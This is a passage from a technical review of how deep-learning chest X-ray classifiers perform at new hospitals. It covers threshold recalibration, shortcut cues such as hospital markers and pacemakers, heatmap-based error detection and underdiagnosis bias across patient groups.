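The comparisons of architectures mostly tested networks on films from the hospitals that had supplied the training data. A hospital considering a classifier needs to know how well it will work on that hospital's own patients and equipment. Two recent studies trained networks on ChestX-ray14 and tested them on CheXpert. The average AUC was about 0.51, barely better than chance, in one study and above 0.80 in the other. Most of the other evidence supports the higher figure. But a threshold chosen at one hospital can fail badly at another, even when the classifier still ranks the films well.

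### Tests from 2020 to 2022

Early tests suggested that signs of heart disease transfer between hospitals better than most lung findings. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020), Cohen, Hashir and colleagues trained DenseNets separately on ChestX-ray14, PadChest, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and tested each on X-rays from the others. Of the 18 labels they examined, cardiomegaly, edema and effusion transferred best, while infiltration, a loose term for a hazy area of lung, transferred worst.

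Cohen and colleagues argue that the main problem is inconsistent labels rather than differences in the images. A network learns p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x. A new scanner changes the mix of images but not the correct label for a given image. If two hospitals use a word differently, however, p(y|x) changes, and no single network can be right at both. The researchers reason that a change in the images should reduce performance on every finding, yet more than half of the findings transferred well.

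That reasoning has a gap, because a different scanner could blur a faint texture in the lung but leave the large outline of the heart intact. Other evidence about labels still supports the conclusion. When other researchers relabeled films from ChestX-ray14, their labels often matched the originals poorly, with an F1 score as low as 0.10 for pneumonia.

The team also found that two networks with good AUCs can still disagree about individual patients. It measured agreement with kappa, (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of films on which two networks agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Networks trained on the same films with different seeds had a kappa of 0.75 to 0.86, but networks trained at different hospitals sometimes agreed much less.

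A lower score at a new hospital can also mean that its films are harder to read. Radiologists can serve as a control for this, since harder films should lower their scores too. Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXternal*, took eight models from the CheXpert competition and ran them unchanged on 420 films from the NIH Clinical Center. They scored models and radiologists by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines true and false positives and negatives (TP, FP, TN and FN):

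MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect reader scores 1, and guessing gives about 0.

| Finding | Models, Stanford | Models, NIH | Radiologists, Stanford | Radiologists, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.643 | 0.517 | 0.566 | 0.492 |
| Edema | 0.550 | 0.662 | 0.507 | 0.618 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.621 | 0.673 | 0.671 | 0.642 |
| Average of five findings | 0.570 | 0.578 | 0.568 | 0.537 |

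For cardiomegaly, the models' Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.126 lower at the new hospital than at Stanford, and the radiologists' was 0.074 lower. More than half of the models' drop may therefore reflect harder films. The models' lead over the radiologists shrank from 0.077 to 0.025 and was no longer statistically significant. For edema and effusion, the models' MCC was higher at the new hospital. The radiologists' scores are an imperfect control for film difficulty, because different radiologists read the two sets and the MCC also depends on how common a finding is.

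In another test by Rajpurkar and colleagues, a physician displayed the CheXpert test X-rays on an ordinary monitor and photographed them with a phone, so the patients and labels stayed the same. For cardiomegaly, the models' average AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.921 on the photographs, and their MCC fell from 0.643 to 0.580. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the photographs seem to have affected the models' ranking of patients (AUC) less than their yes-or-no decisions (MCC).

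Algorithms throughout radiology commonly perform worse at new hospitals. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms for many kinds of images. Of these, 81% performed worse in the external test, 49% by at least 0.05 and 24% by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. If changing hospitals made no difference, about half would still look worse by chance, so 81% suggests a real effect. None of the study characteristics the reviewers examined explained the size of the drop. Yu and colleagues also warn that a higher score in an external test can come from an unrepresentative test set or from test data that leaked into training.

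A newer review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), found only six eligible studies, all using CT or MRI. The reviewers screened 318 records and excluded 211 for lacking external validation. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03, but specificity sometimes fell much further. One program for detecting neck fractures kept a sensitivity of about 85%, but its specificity dropped from 94% to 70% in older trauma patients.

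### Seven networks on four collections

Rafferty and Rajan measured much larger losses. They trained seven convolutional networks (two ResNets, a ResNeXt, a DenseNet, two ConvNeXts and an EfficientNet) on each of four collections of PA films and tested every network on all four. Each network's AUC is an average over six labels: no finding, cardiomegaly, pleural effusion, pneumonia, pneumothorax and lung cancer. The table gives the range of these averages across the seven networks.

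| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.742–0.848 | 0.561–0.696 | 0.475–0.613 | 0.543–0.880 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.498–0.582 | 0.760–0.893 | 0.475–0.741 | 0.485–0.860 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.484–0.538 | 0.506–0.685 | 0.869–0.921 | 0.723–0.895 |
| PadChest | 0.533–0.646 | 0.480–0.681 | 0.806–0.830 | 0.923–0.944 |

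On CheXpert, none of the 21 networks trained elsewhere scored above 0.646. Those trained on ChestX-ray14 were close to guessing, with AUPRCs of 0.163 to 0.186. A classifier that guesses has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of positive films. That share would average about 0.167 over the six labels, since the published counts suggest about one label per film.

Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the choice of training and test collections matters more than the choice of network. This fits the results on CheXpert, but not all of the other results. Among networks trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, ResNet101 scored 0.880 and ResNet50 scored 0.590, although they are two sizes of the same design. Controlled comparisons usually find differences of about 0.01 between such networks.

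Chance could explain some of that gap. Only 48 of the selected PadChest films showed a pneumothorax, which leaves about five for the test set, too few for a reliable AUC. But pneumothorax is one of six labels, so a difference on it could change the average by at most 0.17.

For each label, the pair chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score on validation films from the training collection, and then kept it fixed. ResNet101, trained on ChestX-ray14, shows what could happen next:

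| Test set | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.913 | 0.787 | 0.842 |
| PadChest | 0.895 | 0.991 | 0.089 |

The network ranked the Spanish films almost as well as films from its own hospital. But at the old threshold, it flagged 91% of the films without the finding, averaged over the six labels.

### One training hospital and two new sites

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, also trained networks on ChestX-ray14 and tested them on CheXpert, to study whether heat maps can expose a classifier's errors. They used a DenseNet-121 and a ViT-B/16 transformer. Their CheXpert test set had 720 frontal films, labeled by a panel of three or five radiologists. They also tested the networks on 3,000 films from VinDr-CXR, the Vietnamese collection, labeled by five radiologists.

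| Network | New site | Findings averaged | AUC at the training hospital | AUC at the new site (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | CheXpert | 8 | 0.857 | 0.824 (0.794–0.853) |
| ViT-B/16 | CheXpert | 8 | 0.844 | 0.803 (0.766–0.838) |
| DenseNet-121 | VinDr-CXR | 10 | 0.829 | 0.893 (0.881–0.905) |
| ViT-B/16 | VinDr-CXR | 10 | 0.817 | 0.886 (0.874–0.895) |

Chapagai and colleagues attribute the rise at VinDr-CXR to cleaner labels, since software had extracted the ChestX-ray14 labels from reports. This is plausible, because random label errors would lower a true AUC of 0.893 to a measured 0.829 if the error rates among positive and negative labels added up to about 16%, which is less than audits of other collections labelled this way suggest. VinDr-CXR also contains only PA films, which are usually easier to read. The rise therefore does not mean that the networks are more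 accurate on Vietnamese films than on American ones.

On CheXpert, the models' AUC fell more for edema than it did on average. DenseNet-121's AUC for edema fell from 0.91 to 0.83, and the transformer's from 0.91 to 0.76. For cardiomegaly, DenseNet-121's AUC fell from 0.92 at the training hospital to somewhat above 0.82 at Stanford. These results are less encouraging than Cohen's finding that the cardiac signs transfer best. The drop for edema may be partly because it is present in 17% of the CheXpert test films, compared with 2% at the training hospital, where the reports may have mentioned it mainly in obvious cases.

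### Why the two studies disagree

The studies share a training collection and an external test collection, but differ in almost everything else.

| | Rafferty and Rajan | Chapagai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on CheXpert | 0.484–0.538 | 0.824 and 0.803 |
| Networks | Seven convolutional networks | One convolutional network, one transformer |
| Training films | About 25,000, PA only | 76,491, PA and AP |
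| CheXpert test films | About 1,400, PA only | 720, mostly AP where recorded |
| Test labels | Mined from reports | Radiologists reading the images |
| Findings | Six, including "no finding" | Eight, without "no finding" |
| Class balancing | Removed films from the common classes | Gave positive labels up to 8 times the weight |
| Image preparation | Size and brightness scaling not stated | 320 × 320 pixels, one brightness scale for all sites |
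| Training runs | One seed | One run per network |

Neither study tested which of these differences matters, so the explanations below are hypotheses. Simple arithmetic can rule out some of them as the main cause.

Wrong labels in the CheXpert test set would lower the measured AUC, but not by enough to explain the result. Suppose half of the positive labels and 5% of the negative ones are wrong, a pessimistic reading of Rafferty and Rajan's own audit. If the errors are random, a true AUC of 0.82 would be measured as about 0.64 (0.5 + 0.45 × 0.32). The labels also can't be close to random, because a DenseNet trained on CheXpert predicted them with an AUC of 0.848.

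The choice of findings matters even less. Lung cancer in one study and "lesion" in the other come from the same underlying labels, so "no finding" is the only label that Chapagai's group left out. If a network did no better than chance on that label but scored 0.82 on the other five, its average would still be 0.77. The difference in views should have favored Rafferty and Rajan, who trained and tested only on PA films.

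They balanced the classes with one-sided selection, which removes films of the common class that are redundant or that closely resemble the rarer classes. They did this before dividing the films into training and test sets, so the test sets probably lost some of the films that were hardest to classify. This may have inflated the internal AUCs and made the drop look larger, but the external test sets were balanced the same way, which should have made them easier too.

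Image preparation is a more likely explanation. When ResNet50 was trained on ChestX-ray14 and tested on MIMIC-CXR, its average sensitivity was 0.999 and its average specificity 0.001. It assigned all six labels to nearly every film, including both "no finding" and lung cancer. (The paper's text gives the two numbers in the opposite order, which would mean that the network assigned almost no labels.) A different mix of patients is very unlikely to cause this, but a mismatch in brightness could, because the network would then receive pixel values unlike any in its training data. Chapagai's group converted every film to the same brightness scale and checked for films stored with black and white reversed. The networks might also have relied on cues specific to one hospital, such as text markers in the corner of the film.

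An error in the scoring software is also possible. If one collection listed its labels in a different order from the others, the average AUC would be near 0.5 for every network, as it was on CheXpert. But a network trained on CheXpert reached 0.880 on PadChest, which would be very unlikely if the label orders differed. Still, some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. ResNet50's internal results on CheXpert include a sensitivity of 0.838, a specificity of 0.786 and an F1 score of 0.846, but for a finding present in one film in six, that sensitivity and specificity would give an F1 of about 0.58.

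Differences in random seed might explain why similar networks scored so differently on PadChest, but they are unlikely to explain the CheXpert results, because all seven networks trained on ChestX-ray14 failed there.

The near-chance results look like an exception compared with other studies. CheXzero, trained on MIMIC-CXR, averaged 0.889 on the radiologist-labeled CheXpert films, whereas Rafferty and Rajan's MIMIC-CXR networks scored 0.498 to 0.582 on their CheXpert films. In the other direction, the models in CheXternal were trained on Stanford films and still performed well on NIH films. The near-chance results therefore most likely come from a problem with image preparation or scoring, made worse by noisy labels, rather than a general inability of these networks to rank films from a new hospital.

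### Reruns that would settle the question

Chapagai and colleagues have released their networks, thresholds and code, so the easiest test would be to run their DenseNet-121 on Rafferty and Rajan's CheXpert test films and score it against the report-mined labels. The reverse test would be to run Rafferty and Rajan's networks on the 720 films that radiologists labeled.

| Rerun | An AUC near 0.8 would point to | An AUC near 0.5 would point to |
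|---|---|---|
| Chapagai's network on Rafferty and Rajan's test films, with Chapagai's image preparation | A problem in how Rafferty and Rajan trained their networks or prepared the images | A problem in their test films or labels |
| Rafferty and Rajan's networks on the radiologist-labeled films, with their own image preparation | A problem in their original test films or labels | A problem in training or image preparation |

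A result of about 0.65 in the first rerun would suggest that label errors explain roughly half of the gap. If training or image preparation seems to be at fault, the next test would keep the trained networks and change only the image preparation. If performance then recovered, the cause would be brightness or image size.

An even simpler check, for scrambled labels, is to compute the AUC of each of the six outputs against each of the six labels. If the cardiomegaly output predicts the effusion label better than the cardiomegaly label, and other outputs show similar mismatches, the labels are in the wrong order. Repeating the training with five or ten seeds would then show how much of the remaining variation is due to chance. The results of all these reruns should be given separately for each finding, because an average can hide poor performance on one of them.

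### How the ranking can survive when the threshold fails

Chapagai and colleagues chose each threshold to give the highest F1 score on films from the training hospital. With these thresholds, DenseNet-121's sensitivity for cardiomegaly was 0.409 at that hospital and 0.136 at Stanford, where it detected 30 of 220 cases. It gave only 4 false positives among the 500 other Stanford films. It detected 1 of 121 edema cases, and the transformer detected none.

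At Stanford, 31% of the test films showed an enlarged heart, compared with 2.5% at the training hospital. This difference in prevalence cannot by itself lower sensitivity, which depends only on the patients who have the finding. Those patients' scores must have been lower relative to the threshold at Stanford, either because the network gave lower scores to Stanford films in general or because the Stanford patients had milder enlargement.

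The network flagged 0.8% of the normal hearts at Stanford and about 2% at the training hospital. This is weak evidence that it gives lower scores at Stanford in general, because some of those 2% may be enlarged hearts that the reports didn't mention.

The ten invented films from earlier can illustrate such a shift. Suppose a new hospital's equipment produces darker images, and this lowers the network's output before the sigmoid, z, by 2 for every film. The last column shows the scores after recalibration, which is explained below.

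| Film | Heart enlarged? | Score at the training hospital | Score at the new hospital | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| B | yes | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| C | no | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| D | yes | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| E | no | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| F | no | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| G | yes | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| H | no | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| I | no | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
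| J | no | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The AUC is 0.83 in all three columns, but with a threshold of 0.50, the results are very different:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Enlarged hearts predicted (sum of scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 3 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 5.0 |
| New hospital | 1 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 1.8 |
| After recalibration | 3 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 4.0 |

To recalibrate, the hospital collects some of its own films with reliable labels and fits two numbers, a and b, in

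new probability = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bz))

The number a moves all the scores up or down, and b spreads them out or squeezes them together. In the example, b stays at 1 and a is 1.45, which makes the scores add up to four, the actual number of enlarged hearts. The hospital could instead keep the scores and lower the threshold to 0.18, which flags the same four films. This corrects the decisions but leaves the probabilities wrong, which matters if doctors see them. The example uses the same ten films for fitting and testing, but a real hospital should test on separate films.

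Cohen and colleagues rescaled scores differently to compare their networks fairly. For each test collection, they found the threshold t at which the true-positive rate exceeded the false-positive rate by the most. They then adjusted the scores so that t became 0.5 while 0 and 1 did not change. If t is 0.8, a score of 0.79 becomes 0.49 and counts as negative.

If b is positive, none of these corrections changes the order in which a network ranks the films, so its AUC stays the same. They could have helped with the edema cases at Stanford, where DenseNet-121's AUC was 0.83, but they can't fix a network whose AUC is 0.51, because it ranks films barely better than chance.

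The direction of the shift is also hard to predict. Rafferty and Rajan's thresholds usually flagged far too many films at new hospitals, while Chapagai's missed most of the enlarged hearts at Stanford. The direction can also differ between findings at the same hospital, so each finding needs its own local threshold. At Stanford, the transformer's sensitivity for atelectasis rose from 0.495 to 0.700, but it missed every case of edema.

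### Training on films from several hospitals

Training on X-rays from several hospitals should help a network perform better at new ones, because a cue that predicts the label at only one hospital becomes less useful. It does not fix inconsistent labels. If two hospitals mean different things by "infiltration", the network has to learn a compromise between them.

When Cohen and colleagues trained a network on all their collections together, it outperformed almost all the networks trained on a single collection. The team attributes this advantage to the training data including films from the same hospitals as the test films, not to a better ability to handle unfamiliar hospitals. To measure that ability, researchers have to leave all of the test hospital's films out of training.

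Some studies report that training on films from several hospitals improves performance at hospitals left out of training. Suleman and colleagues cite one with 610,000 chest X-rays from five institutions, in which networks trained jointly did better on external films than networks trained at single sites. How researchers combine the films may matter too. *Multi-Domain Balanced Sampling Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chest X-ray Pathology Prediction Models* (2021) reports a benefit from balancing the sources during training, which keeps the largest collection from dominating. Suleman's review also found smaller drops in performance among programs trained at several centers, but the comparison covers only six studies of different diseases, so the difference could easily be a coincidence.

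Large multi-hospital projects don't necessarily show whether training on varied sources helps. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Development and External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Method*, used 795,055 chest X-rays from 13 datasets in four countries. Their network averaged an AUC of 0.961 over 26 diagnoses on its test set, and scored 0.963 for lung opacity in an external test. Without a comparison network trained at a single hospital, these scores don't show how much the variety of sources contributed. A fair comparison would also train both networks on the same number of X-rays, since adding hospitals usually adds X-rays.

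### Fine-tuning and resetting thresholds locally

A hospital can also fine-tune a finished network by continuing its training on local films. This changes the network's internal weights, so it can alter the ranking. Cohen and colleagues advise against fine-tuning, arguing that the network would mostly learn the local radiologists' habits and would then score higher on local labels without recognizing disease any better. They base this on their results with combined collections, not on an experiment with fine-tuning.

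Their objection is strongest when the local labels come from radiologists' reports, which may not mention slight enlargement of the heart. Fine-tuning on such labels may suit a hospital that only wants to reproduce its radiologists' reports, but not one that wants to find enlarged hearts. Labels from a panel of radiologists or from echocardiography would avoid much of the problem, but collecting enough of them for fine-tuning is expensive.

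Resetting thresholds takes far fewer labeled films because it adjusts only one number per finding. Chapagai and colleagues recommend doing this before using a classifier at a new hospital, but they did not measure how well their networks performed with the reset thresholds. Rafferty and Rajan kept their thresholds fixed because they think hospitals can rarely recalibrate them in practice. A hospital's ability to do so depends largely on whether it can get enough films labeled and whether the software allows the threshold to be changed.

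The number of films a hospital needs to measure a model's sensitivity depends mainly on how common the finding is. With 50 enlarged hearts in the local sample, a measured sensitivity of 75% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. To find 50, a hospital would have to label about 160 films if 31% of its films show an enlarged heart, or about 2,000 if 2.5% do.

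## Shortcuts in the images and differences between patient groups

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. For example, a bedside view can be a shortcut for an enlarged heart. Shortcuts may explain some of the poorer results at new hospitals, and they can make a network less accurate for some groups of patients than for others. Experiments show that networks can identify the hospital a film came from and the patient's age, sex and race. There is much less evidence about how far they rely on this information to detect heart disease.

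### Recognizing the hospital

The founding experiment in this area, reported by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The team trained DenseNet-121 networks on the NIH images, on the Mount Sinai images and on both, and kept the Indiana images for external testing. They also trained the networks to predict cardiomegaly, edema and effusion, but reported AUCs only for pneumonia.

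| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set. But at each hospital separately, it did no better than a network trained only on that hospital's data.

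The combined score is high because pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's films than in the other's. Software labeled 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH films. So in roughly 73% of the positive-negative pairs in the combined test set, the film with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from NIH. A network can rank the pneumonia film higher in such a pair just by recognizing the hospital.

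Suppose a program gives every Mount Sinai film the same score and every NIH film a lower one. Pairs from the same hospital are ties, which count as half, so the program's AUC is

0.5 + (a − b)/2

where a is the share of positive films that come from Mount Sinai and b is the share of negative films that do. When Zech and colleagues scored films this way, ignoring the images completely, the AUC for pneumonia was 0.861.

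Cardiomegaly would give a similar result. It was present in 33.7% of the Mount Sinai films and 2.5% of the NIH films, so about 84% of the positive films and 20% of the negative ones came from Mount Sinai. A classifier that used only the hospital to predict cardiomegaly would therefore have an AUC of about 0.82.

This matters because networks can tell the hospitals apart. A network trained to identify where a film came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH films, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films and 95.6% of the Indiana films. One strong cue was the metal marker that technicians place in a corner of the film to show left or right. Cropping out the corners would not have solved the problem. When the team divided each film into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty.

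### Changing how common the disease is at each hospital

A network may be able to recognize a hospital without using this when it looks for disease. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the team varied how many of those cases came from each hospital. The second column below gives the result of the formula above for each set.

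| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network's AUC, both training hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the networks scored on new films from the same two hospitals, but their scores on films from Indiana did not improve. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, because the team designed the sets to differ only in where the pneumonia cases came from.

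The evidence that the shortcut made the networks worse elsewhere is weaker. Only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia, and the intervals for the lowest and highest AUCs there (0.552 to 0.730 and 0.645 to 0.819) overlap. In the main experiment, the network trained on all the films from both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, even though it could have learned the shortcut. Training on films from several hospitals may still be worthwhile, but developers should report the AUC for each hospital separately, because a combined figure can greatly overstate performance.

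Rafferty and Rajan found that networks can also tell the large public collections apart. They trained a DenseNet-161 to identify whether a film came from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 or PadChest. It correctly identified about 90% of the CheXpert films and almost all of the others, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. All the films were PA views, so the network was not just separating bedside films from standing ones.

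The network may have partly recognized how the files were prepared rather than anything about the hospitals. The MIMIC-CXR team, for example, adjusted the contrast of its JPEG images before releasing them. Recognizing the collection also doesn't help a network trained on only one, because all its training films, with or without disease, come from the same place.

Networks can also exploit differences within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable test films came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency films were stored with black and white reversed, which Zech and colleagues noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the portable films from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department,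 so knowing where a film came from would help predict pneumonia.

### Pacemakers, bedside films and text markers

A classifier could use several things on a chest X-ray as shortcuts for detecting heart disease. People with pacemakers usually have a heart condition. People with breathing tubes and central lines are often very ill, and many have fluid in their lungs. The word "portable" on a film indicates that the patient was too sick to go to the radiology department.

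A calculation shows how much such cues could add to a score. For a cue that is either present or absent, the same formula gives the AUC from the cue alone. Here, a is the share of enlarged hearts that have the cue, and b is the share of normal hearts that have it. The frequencies below are invented.

| Cue | Films with an enlarged heart | Films with a normal heart | AUC from the cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
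| Bedside AP view | 70% | 40% | 0.65 |
| Any tube, line or device | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Pacemaker | 15% | 2% | 0.57 |

A pacemaker is a strong clue when present, but it is too rare to raise the AUC much. Even so, a network that relied on pacemakers would more easily flag people whose heart disease doctors have already treated, and would be more likely to miss people with an enlarged heart and no diagnosis yet, who have the most to gain from the test. Zech and colleagues similarly warn that a network that learns to detect the chest tubes used to treat collapsed lungs could miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

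There is little evidence about pacemakers. Rafferty and Rajan cite earlier work in which pacemakers and defibrillators acted as proxies for chronic heart disease in CheXpert, but they did not test this themselves. CheXpert's labels don't help much, because "support devices" covers pacemakers along with every kind of tube and line. If someone marked the films that show a pacemaker, it would be easy to score a network separately on films with and without one, or to repeat the test without those patients. A similar split, by chest tube, showed a large difference in AUC in the earlier comparison of foundation models.

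Use of the AP view is harder to classify as a shortcut, because a good reader also considers the view and allows for its magnification. A network could learn to do the same, or it could instead treat the AP view as evidence of an enlarged heart because bedside patients are sicker. Showing that a network recognizes AP films does not distinguish between these possibilities. A better test would compare its scores for AP and PA films of patients whose heart size is known from ultrasound or MRI.

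Text markers are easier to deal with, since a developer can black them out before training. But the experiment with the 49 regions suggests that a network would still identify the hospital from other cues.

### Adding one finding to a film with RoentMod

A more direct way to look for shortcuts is to change one thing in an X-ray and see whether the predictions change. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, built a program that edits a real X-ray according to a short written prompt. It adds random noise to the image, then removes it step by step while guiding the result toward the prompt. The noise level controls how much of the original image is kept. The program uses the weights of RoentGen, an image generator trained on MIMIC-CXR, without further training.

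Two readers examined 800 edited films, made by adding each of eight findings to 100 normal films. They judged 93% of them realistic, although the team included no real films for comparison. The requested finding was visible in 92% of the films edited to show cardiomegaly, 97% of those for edema and 93% of those for pleural effusion. The team dropped emphysema and lung nodules, which the program added less reliably.

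It then ran four existing classifiers on normal films before and after editing. Two were DenseNet-121 networks, one trained on several collections and the other only on NIH films. The other two were the foundation models ElixrB and Ark+. To compare the models, the team converted each probability to a percentile among all of that model's predictions.

In every model, adding one finding changed the predictions for the others. The effect was largest in ElixrB, whose predictions for pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. It was smallest in Ark+, but adding a lung mass still raised that model's predictions for all the other findings by 20 to 58 points. The network trained only on NIH films showed fewer signs of shortcuts than the one trained on several collections.

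Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models treat any disease as evidence of every other disease. That is plausible for unrelated pairs, such as edema raising the prediction for a hernia. The test is much less convincing for cardiomegaly, because the editing program often enlarged the heart when it was meant to add only a different finding. The readers saw cardiomegaly in 92% of the films edited to add edema and in 35% to 50% of those edited to add other findings, so a classifier that raised its probability of cardiomegaly on these films may have been correct.

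The editing itself could also affect the predictions, since each comparison was between a real film and a partly synthetic one. Running normal films through the program with a prompt for a normal film would show the size of this effect. Percentiles can also exaggerate the changes. For a rare finding, most films have probabilities close to zero, so a film can rise by 50 percentile points and still be far below any reasonable threshold.

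### Retraining with edited films

The team then trained a new DenseNet-121 on 65,315 real NIH films and 136,000 synthetic ones made by editing. Because the editing program tended to add extra findings, the labels accounted for these too. For example, a film edited to add edema was labeled 0.92 for cardiomegaly, because the readers had seen an enlarged heart in 92% of such films.

In the new network, adding one finding had much less effect on the predictions for others, though the network still overestimated the probability of cardiomegaly when edema was added. It also made a new kind of mistake, tending to underestimate the probability of a finding when another was present, because each training edit had added a single finding. This could matter for heart failure, where an enlarged heart, edema and effusions often occur together.

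The network trained with synthetic films had an AUC 3% to 19% higher on NIH and MIMIC-CXR films than the existing network trained only on real NIH films. In external tests, its AUC was 1% to 11% higher for five of the six findings. Removing shortcuts may not be the only reason for these gains. The two networks were trained differently, and the image generator was trained on MIMIC-CXR, so the synthetic films carried information from that dataset. A fairer comparison would be with the same network trained on the same number of synthetic films, but without pairing each normal film with edited versions of itself. Models trained on much larger collections of real films still did better on external films.

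### Can heatmaps reveal a wrong answer?

Many classifiers come with a heatmap that shows which parts of the image contributed most to a prediction. If a network classifies a heart as enlarged but the heatmap highlights a text marker, a doctor has reason to distrust the prediction. Chapagai and colleagues used the two networks they had trained on ChestX-ray14 to test whether heatmaps can reveal individual errors in this way.

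The main method, Grad-CAM, makes a heatmap by combining the outputs of filters near the end of the network, giving more weight to those that matter most for the finding. A hit meant that the map's hottest point fell inside the area a radiologist had marked. For cardiomegaly, DenseNet-121 had a hit rate of 0.964 at the training hospital, but the heart is an easy target because it is large and always in roughly the same place. On 520 findings of various kinds in CheXpert films, the hit rate was 0.575, compared with 0.888 for radiologists.

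To try to detect errors without a radiologist's markings, the team divided the share of the heatmap's intensity that fell inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If 80% of the intensity is in a chest that fills half the image, this "enrichment" is 1.6. A value of 1 means that the heatmap is no more concentrated on the chest than elsewhere. For DenseNet-121, typical values were between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and incorrect positive calls.

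The next table gives the AUC for separating DenseNet-121's true positives from its false positives. Confidence is the distance between the network's output and its threshold.

| Test set | Confidence alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment to a confidence-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| CheXpert | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

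The results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for a detector set up at the training hospital, for both networks and at all three sites. At VinDr-CXR, adding enrichment made the DenseNet-121 detector worse. More concentrated heatmaps had gone with slightly more errors in the training hospital's films but went with fewer in the Vietnamese films, so the rule the detector had learned was wrong for the Vietnamese films. Refitting the detector with labels from each new site made it somewhat better at finding missed diagnoses (by up to 0.052), but no better at finding false alarms.

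The mathematics of the heatmap helps to explain this. In a DenseNet, the full map M, before Grad-CAM sets its negative values to zero, satisfies

sum of M over all positions = (number of positions) × (z − b)

where z is the network's raw output for the finding and b is a constant. The heatmap therefore shows where the evidence behind the output is located, but it is not a separate check on that evidence. If a network is confidently wrong about an enlarged heart, the evidence will usually be at the heart, just as it would be if the network were right.

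The enrichment test could miss a network that relies on pacemakers or central lines to detect heart disease, because it measures whether the heatmap falls on the chest, and these devices are on the chest too. Heatmaps may still help developers discover shortcuts when they look through many films, as with the metal markers at NIH. The network's confidence was a better guide to whether to trust a single prediction, though a modest one. Keeping only the more confident half of DenseNet-121's positive calls in VinDr-CXR reduced the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%.

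### Which patients get a false "no finding"

If a program decides which films a radiologist reads first, calling a sick patient's film normal is an especially harmful error. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured how often this error occurs in different patient groups. They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and all three combined, and calculated the underdiagnosis rate, the share of people with a disease label whom the network marked "no finding".

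In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. Women and younger patients also had higher rates in CheXpert and the combined collection. In ChestX-ray14, the rate was highest for men and people over 80, but the test set had only 37 "no finding" films from people over 80.

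These figures cover all diseases together, so they do not show how often the networks missed enlarged hearts. Compared with all patients who had a disease, those the networks missed were more likely to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion.

The groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, so the networks seemed biased toward labeling these patients as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that lower accuracy alone does not explain this pattern, because it would have made both kinds of error more common.

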